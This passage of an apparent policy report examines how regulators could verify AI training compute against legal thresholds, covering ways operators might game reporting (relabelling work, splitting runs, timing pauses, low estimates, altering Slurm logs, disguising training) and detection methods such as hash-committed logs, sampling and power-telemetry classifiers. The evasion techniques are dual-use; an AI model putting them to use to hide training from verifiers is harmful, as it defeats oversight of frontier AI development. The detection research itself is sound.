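The most useful label for an operator depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten report that MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP but set a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes further work on models that existed before the agreement. An operator could therefore get approval for a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP by declaring it a new model, but not by declaring it further work on an old one. The verifier can tell which it is by checking whether the run started from the old model's parameters.

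The Soviet Union tried something similar with weapons. In November 1990, 22 states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a legal commentary on the later settlement, the Soviet Union left over 6,000 of these weapons out of its count. It argued that the treaty's counting rules didn't cover weapons held by its naval infantry, coastal defence and certain other organisations. It later agreed to count some of them but still excluded almost 5,500. The other 21 signatories all rejected its reading.

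### Splitting one project

A company could split a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP between two subsidiaries. The first would do half the training and pass the parameters to the second, which would finish training with a different cloud provider. Each would report a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The reuse test would add the two runs together, but only if the rule applies across legal entities and someone can see both runs.

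*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this "compute structuring", meaning that a developer splits or modifies its computing jobs to avoid regulation. The term comes from finance, where structuring means breaking up a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. Besides runs split into successive stages, it also covers runs split among several sites at once and training disguised as other work.

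They propose that cloud providers look for it. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs, that each can identify its customers, and that providers would report large jobs to one another or to a central body. Providers would use information they mostly collect already, such as the hardware and hours a customer reserved, the bandwidth between servers, and the traffic entering and leaving the cluster. They wouldn't read the customer's code or data.

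The provider would compare each job with limits on total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. It would classify a job over all three limits as training, and a job over one or two as possible training. To catch fragments of a larger run, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ operations where the law's threshold is 10²⁶. The provider would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs, including successive ones and simultaneous ones that exchange a lot of data. A customer whose combined operations or speed were too high would face an inspection.

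Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible. Splitting a training run doesn't reduce the total compute, and disguising it can add activity but can't remove the computation that training needs. This is a good argument, but they didn't test the method on real jobs.

The method would also flag many honest customers. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that training a frontier model would take at least three years. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit would be about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, the 16-bit peak of roughly 1,070 H100s. Anyone renting more chips than that would face an inspection, including a company that only served a chatbot or a laboratory that ran a hundred unrelated jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP one after another. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies can afford frontier training and missing a dangerous run would be worse. But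 the inspector would still have to decide which jobs belonged together, and an unclear definition would make that as hard as before.

The proposal also depends on an independent cloud provider, because an operator that owns its cluster would be reporting on itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), on which Seferis and Fist build, describes detecting a run split between one provider's data centres as fairly easy, but detecting one split across several providers as much harder. Sharing customers' details between providers could expose commercial secrets and raise antitrust problems.

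Seferis and Fist wrote that their method would fail in one technical case, when groups of chips train a model together while exchanging almost no data. They doubted this would work for frontier models, partly because the experiments they cited used only 32 chips. Rahman's later simulation suggests that split training is feasible at much larger scales, and Kryś and colleagues think developers could probably disguise the communication. The conclusion therefore looks sound for runs split into successive stages but doubtful for runs split among sites.

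### Timing the work around a date

Suppose operators must report, at the end of each quarter, every run that has passed 10²⁶ FLOP. On the morning of 29 March, a run on the 50,000 H100s in the worked example stands at 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it would pass the threshold in a little over two days. The operator pauses it for maintenance until 1 April, so the run first appears in the report for 30 June. The three-day pause delays reporting of the run by three months, and the operator may have released the model by then.

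The EU has a real cut-off of this kind. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Mayer Brown's July 2026 summary still gives that deadline.

The extension covers a model's entire lifecycle, and the European Commission treats any later development by the same company, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. This makes it harder to split one model into several small ones, but it gives companies a reason to present new work as a further stage of an old model. The Commission treats each large pretraining run as the start of a new lifecycle, so a company can't present a newly pretrained model this way, but it apparently could do so after putting an enormous amount of reinforcement learning into an old one.

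### Estimating low every time

If a rule allows estimates a 30% margin, as the EU's does, an operator can stay within the margin and still declare a run below a threshold that its engineers think the run exceeded. For example, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the engineers may think a run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP while the operator declares 9.5 × 10²⁵, which is within the margin because the engineers' figure is 26% higher.

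A single low estimate is weak evidence that an operator is deliberately underreporting compute, because an unbiased method gives a low estimate about half the time. If a verifier compared ten independent estimates from such a method with measured totals, the chance that all ten were too low would be about one in a thousand. Real estimates may share an honest mistake, such as an outdated utilisation figure, but an operator has a much weaker excuse if it keeps using that figure after learning of the error.

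A rule could reduce the temptation by requiring operators to report a central estimate and comparing the top of the estimate's range with the threshold. An honest operator with a central estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ would then have to declare a run that was probably below the threshold.

### Honest versions of the same facts

All four patterns can have innocent explanations. Large companies have teams working on unrelated models, and chips sometimes need maintenance in the last week of March. A company may also use several sites because it can't get enough electricity at one. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 well above 100 megawatts, and cite Google's Gemini 1.5 as a model trained across several data centres.

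Definitions also go out of date as training methods change. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy writers from Google DeepMind, estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, distillation and training for reasoning. An operator that files such work under "other research" may simply be using categories that made sense when it set up its accounts.

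Regulators add to the confusion by leaving terms open. Companies' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, as Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal the choices behind companies' safety claims without dictating them. The same approach could work for compute categories.

A verifier can look at how an operator's labels have changed to distinguish gaming from honest classification. An operator that has filed the same kind of work under "evaluation" for three years is more believable than one that started doing so when its main model approached the threshold.

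Labels should also be consistent across documents. Suppose a company tells investors that it spent $1 billion training one flagship model, claims a tax credit for the same project, and tells the verifier that the work was twelve unrelated experiments. At least one of these accounts needs correcting. Tax law and AI law may define research differently, so the wording needn't match, but the verifier can check whether the company grouped the same jobs each time. Dean and Larsen want companies to put their compute figures in financial disclosures, where misreporting carries liability. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

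Labels are most convincing when the operator chose them before starting the work and before knowing how close the total would come to the threshold. The EU already expects companies to estimate a model's total compute before the large pretraining run and to monitor it afterwards. The AI Office can also demand documents. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. An operator could still choose misleading labels years in advance and use them consistently.

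### Drafting remedies

Five changes to the rules would make gaming harder, though each helps with only some of the patterns.

| Remedy | Favourable category | Splitting | Timing | Low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up related runs | Little help | Strong | Helps if a run pauses and resumes | No help |
| Count all work that improves a model | Strong | Little help | No help | No help |
| Rule on unclear cases in advance | Strong, if the operator asks | Strong, if the operator asks | Little help | Can fix the method |
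| Prevent changes to labels | Some help | Some help | Little help | Helps if the method is fixed too |
| Revise the definitions regularly | Strong, but late | Some help, but late | Can make it worse | Little help |

**Adding up related runs** requires a definition of "related". Common ownership is simple to check but also groups unrelated runs. Twenty independent teams in one company, each using 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would together exceed 10²⁶ FLOP even though no single model came close to that total. The reuse test is fairer, but the verifier has to trace files between companies and cloud providers.

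**A catch-all definition** covers any computation that improves a model, whatever the operator calls it. The EU's general rule comes close to this. Dean and Larsen also count all computation that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit they can't give a precise definition. Almost any useful test improves a model eventually, so a cautious operator might declare far too much and still not know whether it had complied.

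To check the labels, Dean and Larsen propose that each company describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it has classified as not improving capabilities. They argue that stronger audits could limit the overall error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. In the worked example, 6% is 6.5 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 50% utilisation. This is well below the threshold, but a company with ten such clusters could hide a run above the threshold within the same 6% error.

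The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further by limiting training runs above the monitored threshold to techniques on an approved list. This would remove most arguments about novel methods, but honest researchers would have to wait for approval of each new method.

**Advance rulings** let an operator ask how a planned job will count. The EU has a comparable procedure for companies that cross its threshold but believe their model poses no systemic risk. The company must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Even after the Commission agrees, the company must notify it again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. Rulings on counting could use the same conditions.

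The disadvantage is delay, which could cost the example cluster's operator more than $50 million in rent if the chips stood idle for a month. The regulator would also need to publish anonymised rulings, or companies with good lawyers would know the rules better than everyone else.

**Permanent labels** prevent an operator from reclassifying work once it knows the total. But research changes direction, and a small experiment may become the basis of a product. If the original label determined what counted, an operator could benefit by calling everything an experiment. It seems better to keep the original label, let the operator add a dated correction with reasons, and use the reuse test to determine what counts.

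**Regular revision** keeps definitions in line with current methods. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training becomes about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would require about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now. The European Commission has set no schedule for reviewing its guidelines. Frequent changes make planning difficult for honest operators, especially if a new definition applies to a run already in progress. Exempting existing runs gives other operators a reason to start runs before a new definition takes effect.

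Even careful drafting will leave some disputes, which the two sides may have to settle without agreeing on what the words mean. The weapons dispute ended this way in June 1991. Moscow promised to cap the disputed forces and make extra reductions equal to the holdings of its naval infantry and coastal defence, which came to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. It also accepted that weapons of the types the treaty limited would generally count "regardless of subordination", but neither Moscow nor Washington formally gave up its interpretation.

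An operator and a verifier who disagree about whether 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of testing counts toward the threshold could do much the same. The operator would accept the duties for a model above the threshold, and both would agree on how to count such work in future. An honest operator might then run safety tests and file reports that the law never required, so it would want to avoid setting a precedent. The Soviet promises were legally binding but formally outside the treaty, which let Moscow accept them without conceding the argument.

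## Scheduler logs and billing records

Before two sides can argue over how to label a job, they must agree that it ran, on which chips and for how long. On a large shared cluster, that information comes mainly from the job scheduler, the program users go through to request a number of chips for a set time. The scheduler queues each job, assigns it servers as they become free, starts it, and stops it if it exceeds its time limit. It can also keep a record of each job.

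Slurm, for example, is a free scheduler that many supercomputing centres use. *Accounting and Resource Limits*, a guide from its developer, SchedMD, explains that administrators can configure Slurm to record every job, and every step within a job, in a text file or a database. The manual for *sacct*, the command that displays these records, lists over a hundred fields. Most cover technical details such as memory use, and a verifier would need only a dozen or so.

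### What one record can prove

Suppose the 50,000 H100s in the worked example produced this invented record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Job number and name | 481207, "ocean_ensemble" |
| User | u1043 |
| Account | climate-7 |
| Servers | 512, with eight chips each, for this job only |
| Submitted | 3 April, 17:42 |
| Started | 4 April, 02:00 |
| Ended | 7 April, 02:00 |
| Final state | Completed, exit code 0 |
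| Energy | 1.06 × 10¹² joules |

If the record is genuine, Slurm reserved 4,096 chips for 72 hours, or 294,912 chip-hours. That is 0.27% of the 108 million chip-hours in the 90-day window. No other Slurm job could use those servers during that time. The recorded energy works out to an average power of about 1 kilowatt per chip, far too much for idle servers. At 50% utilisation, the job could have completed 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 190 such jobs.

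The record doesn't show what the program calculated. The user chose the job's name, so a job called "ocean_ensemble" could have trained a language model. The account shows only which project's allowance the job used.

A job's final state is also weak evidence. Slurm marks a job as completed if it ends with an exit code of zero, and normally as failed if it ends with any other code. The program or script sets that code, so a user could make a successful training run look like a failure by adding one line to the end of the script. An operator that says a run failed should therefore produce more than a list of jobs marked "failed". The state "node fail" is more useful, because Slurm can record which server broke down and the verifier can check the repair records for that server.

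Slurm can also save the script that started the job, but only if an administrator has turned this on. Even then, the script may do little more than launch another program.

An honest operator could easily hand over misleading records. Slurm's energy figure for a job is accurate only if the job doesn't share its servers with other jobs. When Slurm restarts a job under the same number, its command for displaying job records shows only the latest attempt unless the user requests duplicates. If a training run crashed and restarted thirty times, a list made with the default settings could omit most of its chip time.

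A dishonest operator could use Slurm's own commands to change some recorded fields, including the comments and one of the exit codes. It could alter the other fields directly, because it controls the computer that stores the log. Its administrators could also start a program on a server without using Slurm, and the log would then show the server as free.

A scheduler can't stop an authorised user from running unauthorised work. In 2014, the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. The mining used over $150,000 worth of computer time and produced coins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said the jobs were tests, but neither university had authorised such tests. A verifier could check sampled jobs against the projects that the operator had approved beforehand.

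### Cloud bills and metadata

When an operator rents its chips, the cloud provider also has records, and it usually has less to gain than the operator from a false account. *Governing Through the Cloud*, an early proposal to use cloud providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, examined what data the providers collect and how easily a customer could distort it.

| Records | What they help establish | Could the customer distort them? |
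|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment and login details | Who the customer is | Yes, many of them |
| Hardware requested and hours of use | How much compute was available | Very difficult or impossible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | How much work the cluster did, and what kind | Partly, but the work would probably run more slowly |
| Activity of the chips and their memory | How much work each server did, and what kind | Partly, again with a likely loss of speed |
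| Code, data and training settings | What the program did | Providers normally don't collect these |

Providers charge for on-demand servers by the second, minute or hour, and for reserved servers by periods of days to months. A bill for 2,000 eight-chip H100 servers over 30 days covers 11.5 million chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, the chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The customer could use the bill to prove that this rental was too small for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

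A bill is much less useful for showing what the chips did. Customers pay for reserved servers even if they leave them idle, so the same bill could result from idle chips, inference or training. Providers also measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can suggest whether computers elsewhere took part in the same job.

Customers can fake many of their personal details, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends stricter identity checks for the few that rent enough hardware to train a leading model. It suggests copying a practice from banks, which sometimes commission intelligence reports on who really owns a high-risk customer.

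Ansari describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without needing to see the customer's code or data. Ansari also draws on a game-theoretic study of cloud monitoring that RAND published in June 2025. According to that study, identity checks depend on access to data that reveal a customer's identity and intentions, and don't need a compute threshold. This seems right for a front company with no obvious reason to rent thousands of chips. But identity checks would help much less with a well-known AI company, which has good reasons to rent chips for both permitted and forbidden work.

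The United States has moved slowly on such checks. In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. In June 2026, the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government.

A new export rule has since made customer records more important. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies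 a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

The limit covers linked data centres together, and the rule also applies if a data centre switches to this use after the export. Data-centre owners therefore have a strong reason to record which companies use their chips, who owns those companies, and how many chips each one uses. These records would also help a verifier, although the rule depends on who the customer is, not on whether it trains a model.

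### Making records harder to invent

A record is more convincing if it was made before anyone asked about the work. The Slurm scheduler writes log entries as jobs start and finish, so its log is better evidence than a summary the operator prepares after the verifier finds a discrepancy. But the verifier needs a way to tell that the log it receives is the original.

The operator can provide this with a hash, a short fingerprint that some designs for checking inference also use. Every night, it would send the verifier a hash of that day's log. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the log, and it doesn't reveal the log's contents. If the operator later changed even one start time, the hash of the altered log would no longer match the one the verifier received.

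The operator can also arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree so that it doesn't have to show the whole log. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that one entry belonged to a log of 20,000, the operator would disclose that entry and about 15 hashes. It should add a secret random number to each entry before hashing, so that the verifier can't guess likely entries and test whether their hashes match.

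A hash can't show that the log was true. An operator that recorded a training job as a climate simulation would have committed to a false entry. But it would have to decide what to record before it knew which entries the verifier would check or what other evidence the verifier had. If it had sent nightly hashes of a log with no jobs, it couldn't produce a log full of inference jobs after seeing the electricity bill. The verifier should accept only one hash per cluster each night, or the operator could commit to several versions and later reveal the one that suited it best. The operator could add a dated correction for an honest mistake.

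Records held by outsiders can expose a log that was false from the start. Suppose the operator's log shows that half its chips were idle throughout April. If the cluster draws 50 megawatts when busy, a month of full use takes 36 gigawatt-hours. If idle servers draw a fifth of full power, the bill should show about 22 gigawatt-hours. A bill for 33 would mean that the log was wrong or that something else on the site used a lot of electricity. The utility keeps its own copy of the bill, so the operator can't change it without being noticed.

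Staff calendars provide another check on the scheduler log. A large training run normally involves planning meetings, progress reviews and a rota of engineers to handle failures at night. If the log shows only small, unrelated experiments but twenty people attended a weekly meeting about one model's training, the operator would need to explain the discrepancy. The calendars don't prove which job the meetings concerned, and a small team could leave few traces. But rewriting all the calendars convincingly would be difficult, as it would be with engineers' logbooks.

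The verifier can also use the log to identify whom to interview, since every job has a user. Baker and colleagues describe staff interviews as relatively simple and having precedents, but the value of these interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie.

The verifier has to check that the records are independent. For example, a company may calculate its internal bills directly from the scheduler's log, in which case the bills will agree with the log even if the log is false.

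### Comparing two estimates of the same run

Scheduler records also allow a check on the size of a declared run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests checking whether two methods of measuring training compute agree. These are essentially the hardware-based and architecture-based methods in the EU guidelines.

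The verifier can combine them to calculate the utilisation that the operator's figures imply:

implied utilisation = (6 × parameters × training tokens) ÷ (chip-hours × peak FLOP per chip-hour).

Suppose an operator declares a model with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On H100s with 16-bit numbers, the result depends on the chip-hours in the log:

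| Chip-hours in the log | Implied utilisation | Likely interpretation |
|---:|---:|---|
| 12 million | 112% | Impossible with 16-bit numbers |
| 34 million | 40% | Ordinary |
| 70 million | 19% | Inefficient training, or other work under the same job |

In the first case, the log may be missing some jobs, or the operator may have overstated how much the model was trained. The gap could also be innocent. If the run used 8-bit numbers, the peak speed doubles and the implied utilisation drops to a believable 56%.

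In the last case, the operator might have hidden a second training run inside the declared one. If the declared run achieved 40% utilisation, about 36 million chip-hours are unexplained, enough for another 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation. But an honest operator can also have such low utilisation. The Beam model's training, for example, reached only 18%, including the slow periods after restarts. The verifier would therefore need to look at the jobs themselves.

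This comparison takes little effort and can catch careless mistakes and crude lies. It is weaker against a careful operator, which could invent chip-hours that fit its declared model. The verifier should independently confirm at least either the chip-hours or the model details, for example by inspecting the model to count its parameters. Erben and colleagues warn that training compute is hard to estimate for complex architectures. The simple formula doesn't cover the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning, so a run with a lot of reinforcement learning could show misleadingly low utilisation.

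### How many entries to check

A large cluster may run tens of thousands of jobs in 90 days, and a verifier can't investigate them all. But a hidden run above 10²⁶ FLOP would be hard to miss in a random sample. On the cluster in the worked example, such a run would take 58 of the 90 days at 40% utilisation. If the log shows the chips in use throughout, about 65% of the chip-hours must be falsely described.

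With the sampling formula from the inference checks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, five random checks would then find at least one false entry with a probability of

1 − 0.35⁵ ≈ 99.5%.

On a cluster ten times as large, the same run would use only 6.5% of the chip-hours, and the verifier would need about 45 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. On the smaller cluster at 50% utilisation, the hidden run would finish sooner, but five checks would still give the verifier a 97.5% chance of finding it.

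All these figures assume that the verifier recognises every false entry it samples, but a false entry can look exactly like a true one. If the verifier recognises only a fraction d of the false entries it samples, its chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ.

| False share of chip-hours | Checks | Every false entry recognised | One in five recognised |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 65% | 5 | 99.5% | 50.2% |
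| 6.5% | 45 | 95.1% | 44.5% |

For a 95% chance in the second case, the verifier would need 229 checks instead of 45. It may be better to investigate a few entries thoroughly, by re-running part of the work or examining its output files, than to check hundreds briefly.

The verifier also has to sample chip-hours rather than jobs. The hidden run might be a single entry in a log of 20,000 jobs, so 45 jobs picked at random would include it only about 0.2% of the time, and sampling from the log can't find work that the log omits. The verifier should instead pick a random chip from its own list and a random hour, and ask what that chip was doing. If the log has no job on that chip for that hour, the operator is claiming that the chip was idle and has to show that it was.

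### Retention and confidentiality

These checks are useless if the operator has deleted the records. By default, Slurm never deletes job records, according to SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf*, the manual for its accounting database. But administrators can set it to delete them after a number of hours, days or months, and it archives deleted records only if they turn that on. Totals for each account can be kept longer than records of individual jobs, so an operator might still know how many hours a project used but not what it ran.

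Administrators can also delete the saved job scripts and keep the rest of the record. Ole's mailing-list post *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05* describes new settings for this in the 2026 version of Slurm. An operator could do this for an ordinary reason, such as saving space, but the script is often the best clue in the record to what the job did.

An agreement should therefore set its own retention period. A few months would cover a dispute about last quarter's work, but a developer may reuse a checkpoint from a failed run years later. It seems sensible to keep a job's records for as long as the operator keeps any model or checkpoint that came from the job, and for several years after that. These records need little storage. If each took two kilobytes, 20,000 of them would fit in 40 megabytes. Detailed readings from the chips take far more space, so a rule could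 allow operators to delete those sooner.

Companies have better reasons to object to disclosing the logs. Job names, team sizes and the timing of large runs could reveal to a competitor what a company is building and when it will finish. A cloud provider's records also contain information about customers who aren't involved in the dispute. *Governing Through the Cloud* notes that even data about hardware activity could expose details of a customer's data, and that providers would need clear terms for collecting, storing and using the activity data.

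The operator could replace the names of users and projects with codes, and disclose only the entries that the verifier samples. The codes must stay the same over time so that the verifier can tell whether fifty jobs belonged to one project. The verifier could also read the sampled entries on the operator's premises and take away only its conclusions. Calendars need more care because they contain personal information, but the verifier probably needs only the entries about the disputed work.

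### Operators that own their data centres

Many of the largest AI companies own their data centres or work closely with a company that does, so no independent provider has a record of how many chips each project used. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a company shouldn't escape the rules by treating its compute as an internal service, and proposes giving its data-centre division the same duties as an outside provider. This would at least ensure that the records existed, but they would be kept by employees of the company being checked.

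Owning the hardware also makes it easier to tamper with the evidence. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) distinguishes a cloud tenant, which controls its own software but not the underlying system, from an operator that controls the hardware. In theory, the operator is harder to monitor because it could change the scheduler, the log and the readings that the log is supposed to match.

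The chip manufacturer still has records of what it sold, the utility has records of the site's electricity use, and repair contractors have records of which servers they worked on. These can show that a log has the wrong number of chips or far too little activity, but not how the chip-hours were divided between training and inference. Such an operator should have to start sending nightly hashes as soon as it declares the cluster, and let the verifier install its own power meters. If these measures start only after a dispute begins, the verifier will have to rely on the operator's word for how it divided the chip time before then.

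## Telling workloads apart by telemetry and power use

A user can give a job any name in the scheduler log, but the verifier can check that name against the chips' physical behaviour. Training a model, serving one and simulating the weather use a chip's arithmetic units and memory in different patterns, which affect its telemetry (readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use). A program called a classifier can learn from labelled examples to recognise what kind of work produced a set of readings.

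Computing centres first wanted workload classifiers so they could run their machines more efficiently. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released 3,430 labelled jobs from a university cluster and invited others to identify them from seven kinds of reading from each chip. The paper's best classifier was right 93% of the time, using one minute of data from the middle of each job. It did worse on the first minute, possibly because most jobs start by loading data. All the jobs trained neural networks, and the task was to say which of 26 types of network was running, so the result helps little in telling training from inference.

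In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use, and that no one had systematically tested classifiers against operators who disguise their work. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted workloads that a test flags as training. Three studies published between June and October filled much of both gaps.

### How training affects power draw

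Each study emphasises a different physical consequence of training.

The June study, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* by Rahman and Tajdari, stresses energy. Training on a token uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on it, because of the backward pass. An operator can spread this energy over a longer period or train less, but can't avoid using it. But a chip running inference on three times as many tokens would use about the same amount, and the verifier may not know the number of tokens. The version of the classifier meant for practical use ignores absolute power levels when separating training from inference, and relies on how the readings vary over time. The ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic doesn't reliably identify training either, since 35% of the 286 set-ups that weren't training fell within training's range.

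In September, Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimiser update was the most recognisable part of training. The chip's arithmetic units are busy during the forward and backward passes, but during the update the chip probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, which causes a brief dip in current. Inference has no optimiser update, so it doesn't produce this dip.

The October study, by Kimpson and colleagues, looks for a rhythm in a whole building's power use. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, explains the cause. The chips in a large training run alternate in step between computing and exchanging results. Computing takes much more power, so the building's power use rises and falls as they switch. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference doesn't create similar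 patterns.

The usual estimate is that training power cycles about once per second. The October study uses a model from Ko and Zhu (2025), *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, in which power cycles 0.5 to 1.5 times per second and drops by about 30% while the chips communicate. But some runs cycle much more slowly. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose cycles lasted from one second to tens of seconds.

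### What the three studies found

| | June | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers measured | Nine of the chip's built-in readings | Current in the chip's power cables | Power use of a whole facility |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | At least 2 |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 930 recordings from one H200 | Simulated power data |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 97% accuracy | At least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms |

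#### Measurements on real chips

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the flow of data in and out. They ran 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 other jobs, such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier classified 30 seconds of readings at a time and recognised 98.9% of the samples from training jobs. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised jobs from chip models missing from its examples, which is useful because a verifier won't have examples from every new chip.

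If a 3.06% false-alarm rate held for the 50,000 H100s in the worked example, the classifier would flag about 1,500 chips at any moment even if none were training. The verifier would therefore need to look for large groups of chips flagged together. It isn't clear that the rate would hold in a cluster that size, because the largest test used eight chips in one server and the whole experiment took about 117 chip-hours, equal to about eight seconds of the cluster's time.

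Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, doing inference and three forms of training, and of 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier was 97% accurate in tests on language models it hadn't seen before. When they kept only one reading in 256, accuracy was still about 95%, so a cheaper probe would probably be good enough.

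However, their inference examples included only prompt processing and left out text generation, which takes up much of a real service's time. Every training recording also contained at least one complete optimiser update. On a large cluster where a step takes tens of seconds, a five-second recording could easily miss the update, though a longer one would catch it.

#### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre where one job used 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the dominant job as training or inference from five minutes of power readings.

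The rhythm of a real run drifts, because chips overheat and network links get congested. A test that looks for one fixed frequency therefore works badly. It detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. The October detector borrows a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides the readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency. It then looks for a strong signal that moves only slowly from one frequency to another, and scores each possible path:

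V = (ΣL − λ × ΣJ) ÷ N.

L is the signal's strength in a frame relative to the other frequencies, on a logarithmic scale. J is the number of frequency steps the path jumps between frames, N is the number of frames, and λ sets the penalty for jumping. The detector reports training if the best path scores higher than 99% of the simulations without a dominant training run. It found every run with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift.

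The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A meter that averages over a full second blends each high phase with the low phase next to it, and an electricity bill is useless for this purpose. The detector also searches only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so finding the slower H100 jobs would require a wider range and therefore longer frames.

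The main weakness is that the data are simulated. Data centre owners keep most of their detailed power measurements secret, so Ko and Zhu could compare their model of training with reality only in general terms. Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real measurements. There is good evidence that the rhythm exists, because *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes large, synchronised power swings from training at a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. But nobody has tried the October detector on a cluster like that, so its 96% detection rate is still a prediction.

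None of the three studies includes reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads. This is a serious gap because all three methods might classify a reinforcement learning run as inference while its chips are generating rollouts.

### Who controls the reading

The built-in readings pass through software that the operator controls, which could report false values or replay readings recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that special hardware prevents this by protecting the readings, signing them, and making sure nobody has altered the monitoring program. Kimpson and colleagues write in their earlier power study that this protection doesn't exist yet. The June method is more useful today to a cloud provider checking its customers, because the provider controls the system that collects the readings.

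A verifier can own the current probe, so the operator could change the reading only by changing the work itself. But somebody has to attach the probe to the chip's power cables, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the verifier would need to monitor it on site continuously. Fitting probes to all 50,000 chips would take a lot of work, so the verifier would probably have to monitor only a sample. Operators would also worry about leaking secrets, because researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks. One solution might be a sealed device that analyses the signal on the spot and reports only the type of work.

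A verifier can clamp a facility meter around a cable that supplies the building, without access to the chips or their software. However, the meter measures the combined power draw of everything on that cable, including unrelated jobs.

Power readings may also show no rhythm during an ordinary training run. Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so data centre owners have good reasons to smooth them out. Ardestani and colleagues report that when Meta did this on a large training cluster, the pulses from training disappeared. A flat reading is therefore weak evidence that no training took place, unless the verifier knows that the site doesn't smooth its power. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a second meter closer to the chips, which helps only if the smoothing happens between the two meters. An agreement could require operators to declare any smoothing and show the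 verifier how it changes the readings.

The methods can support one another. Rahman and Tajdari also measured a desktop computer's total power at the wall socket during 49 workloads. Some of their disguised training runs made the rest of the computer work much harder, which showed up in the wall measurements but not in the chip's own readings.

### Disguised training

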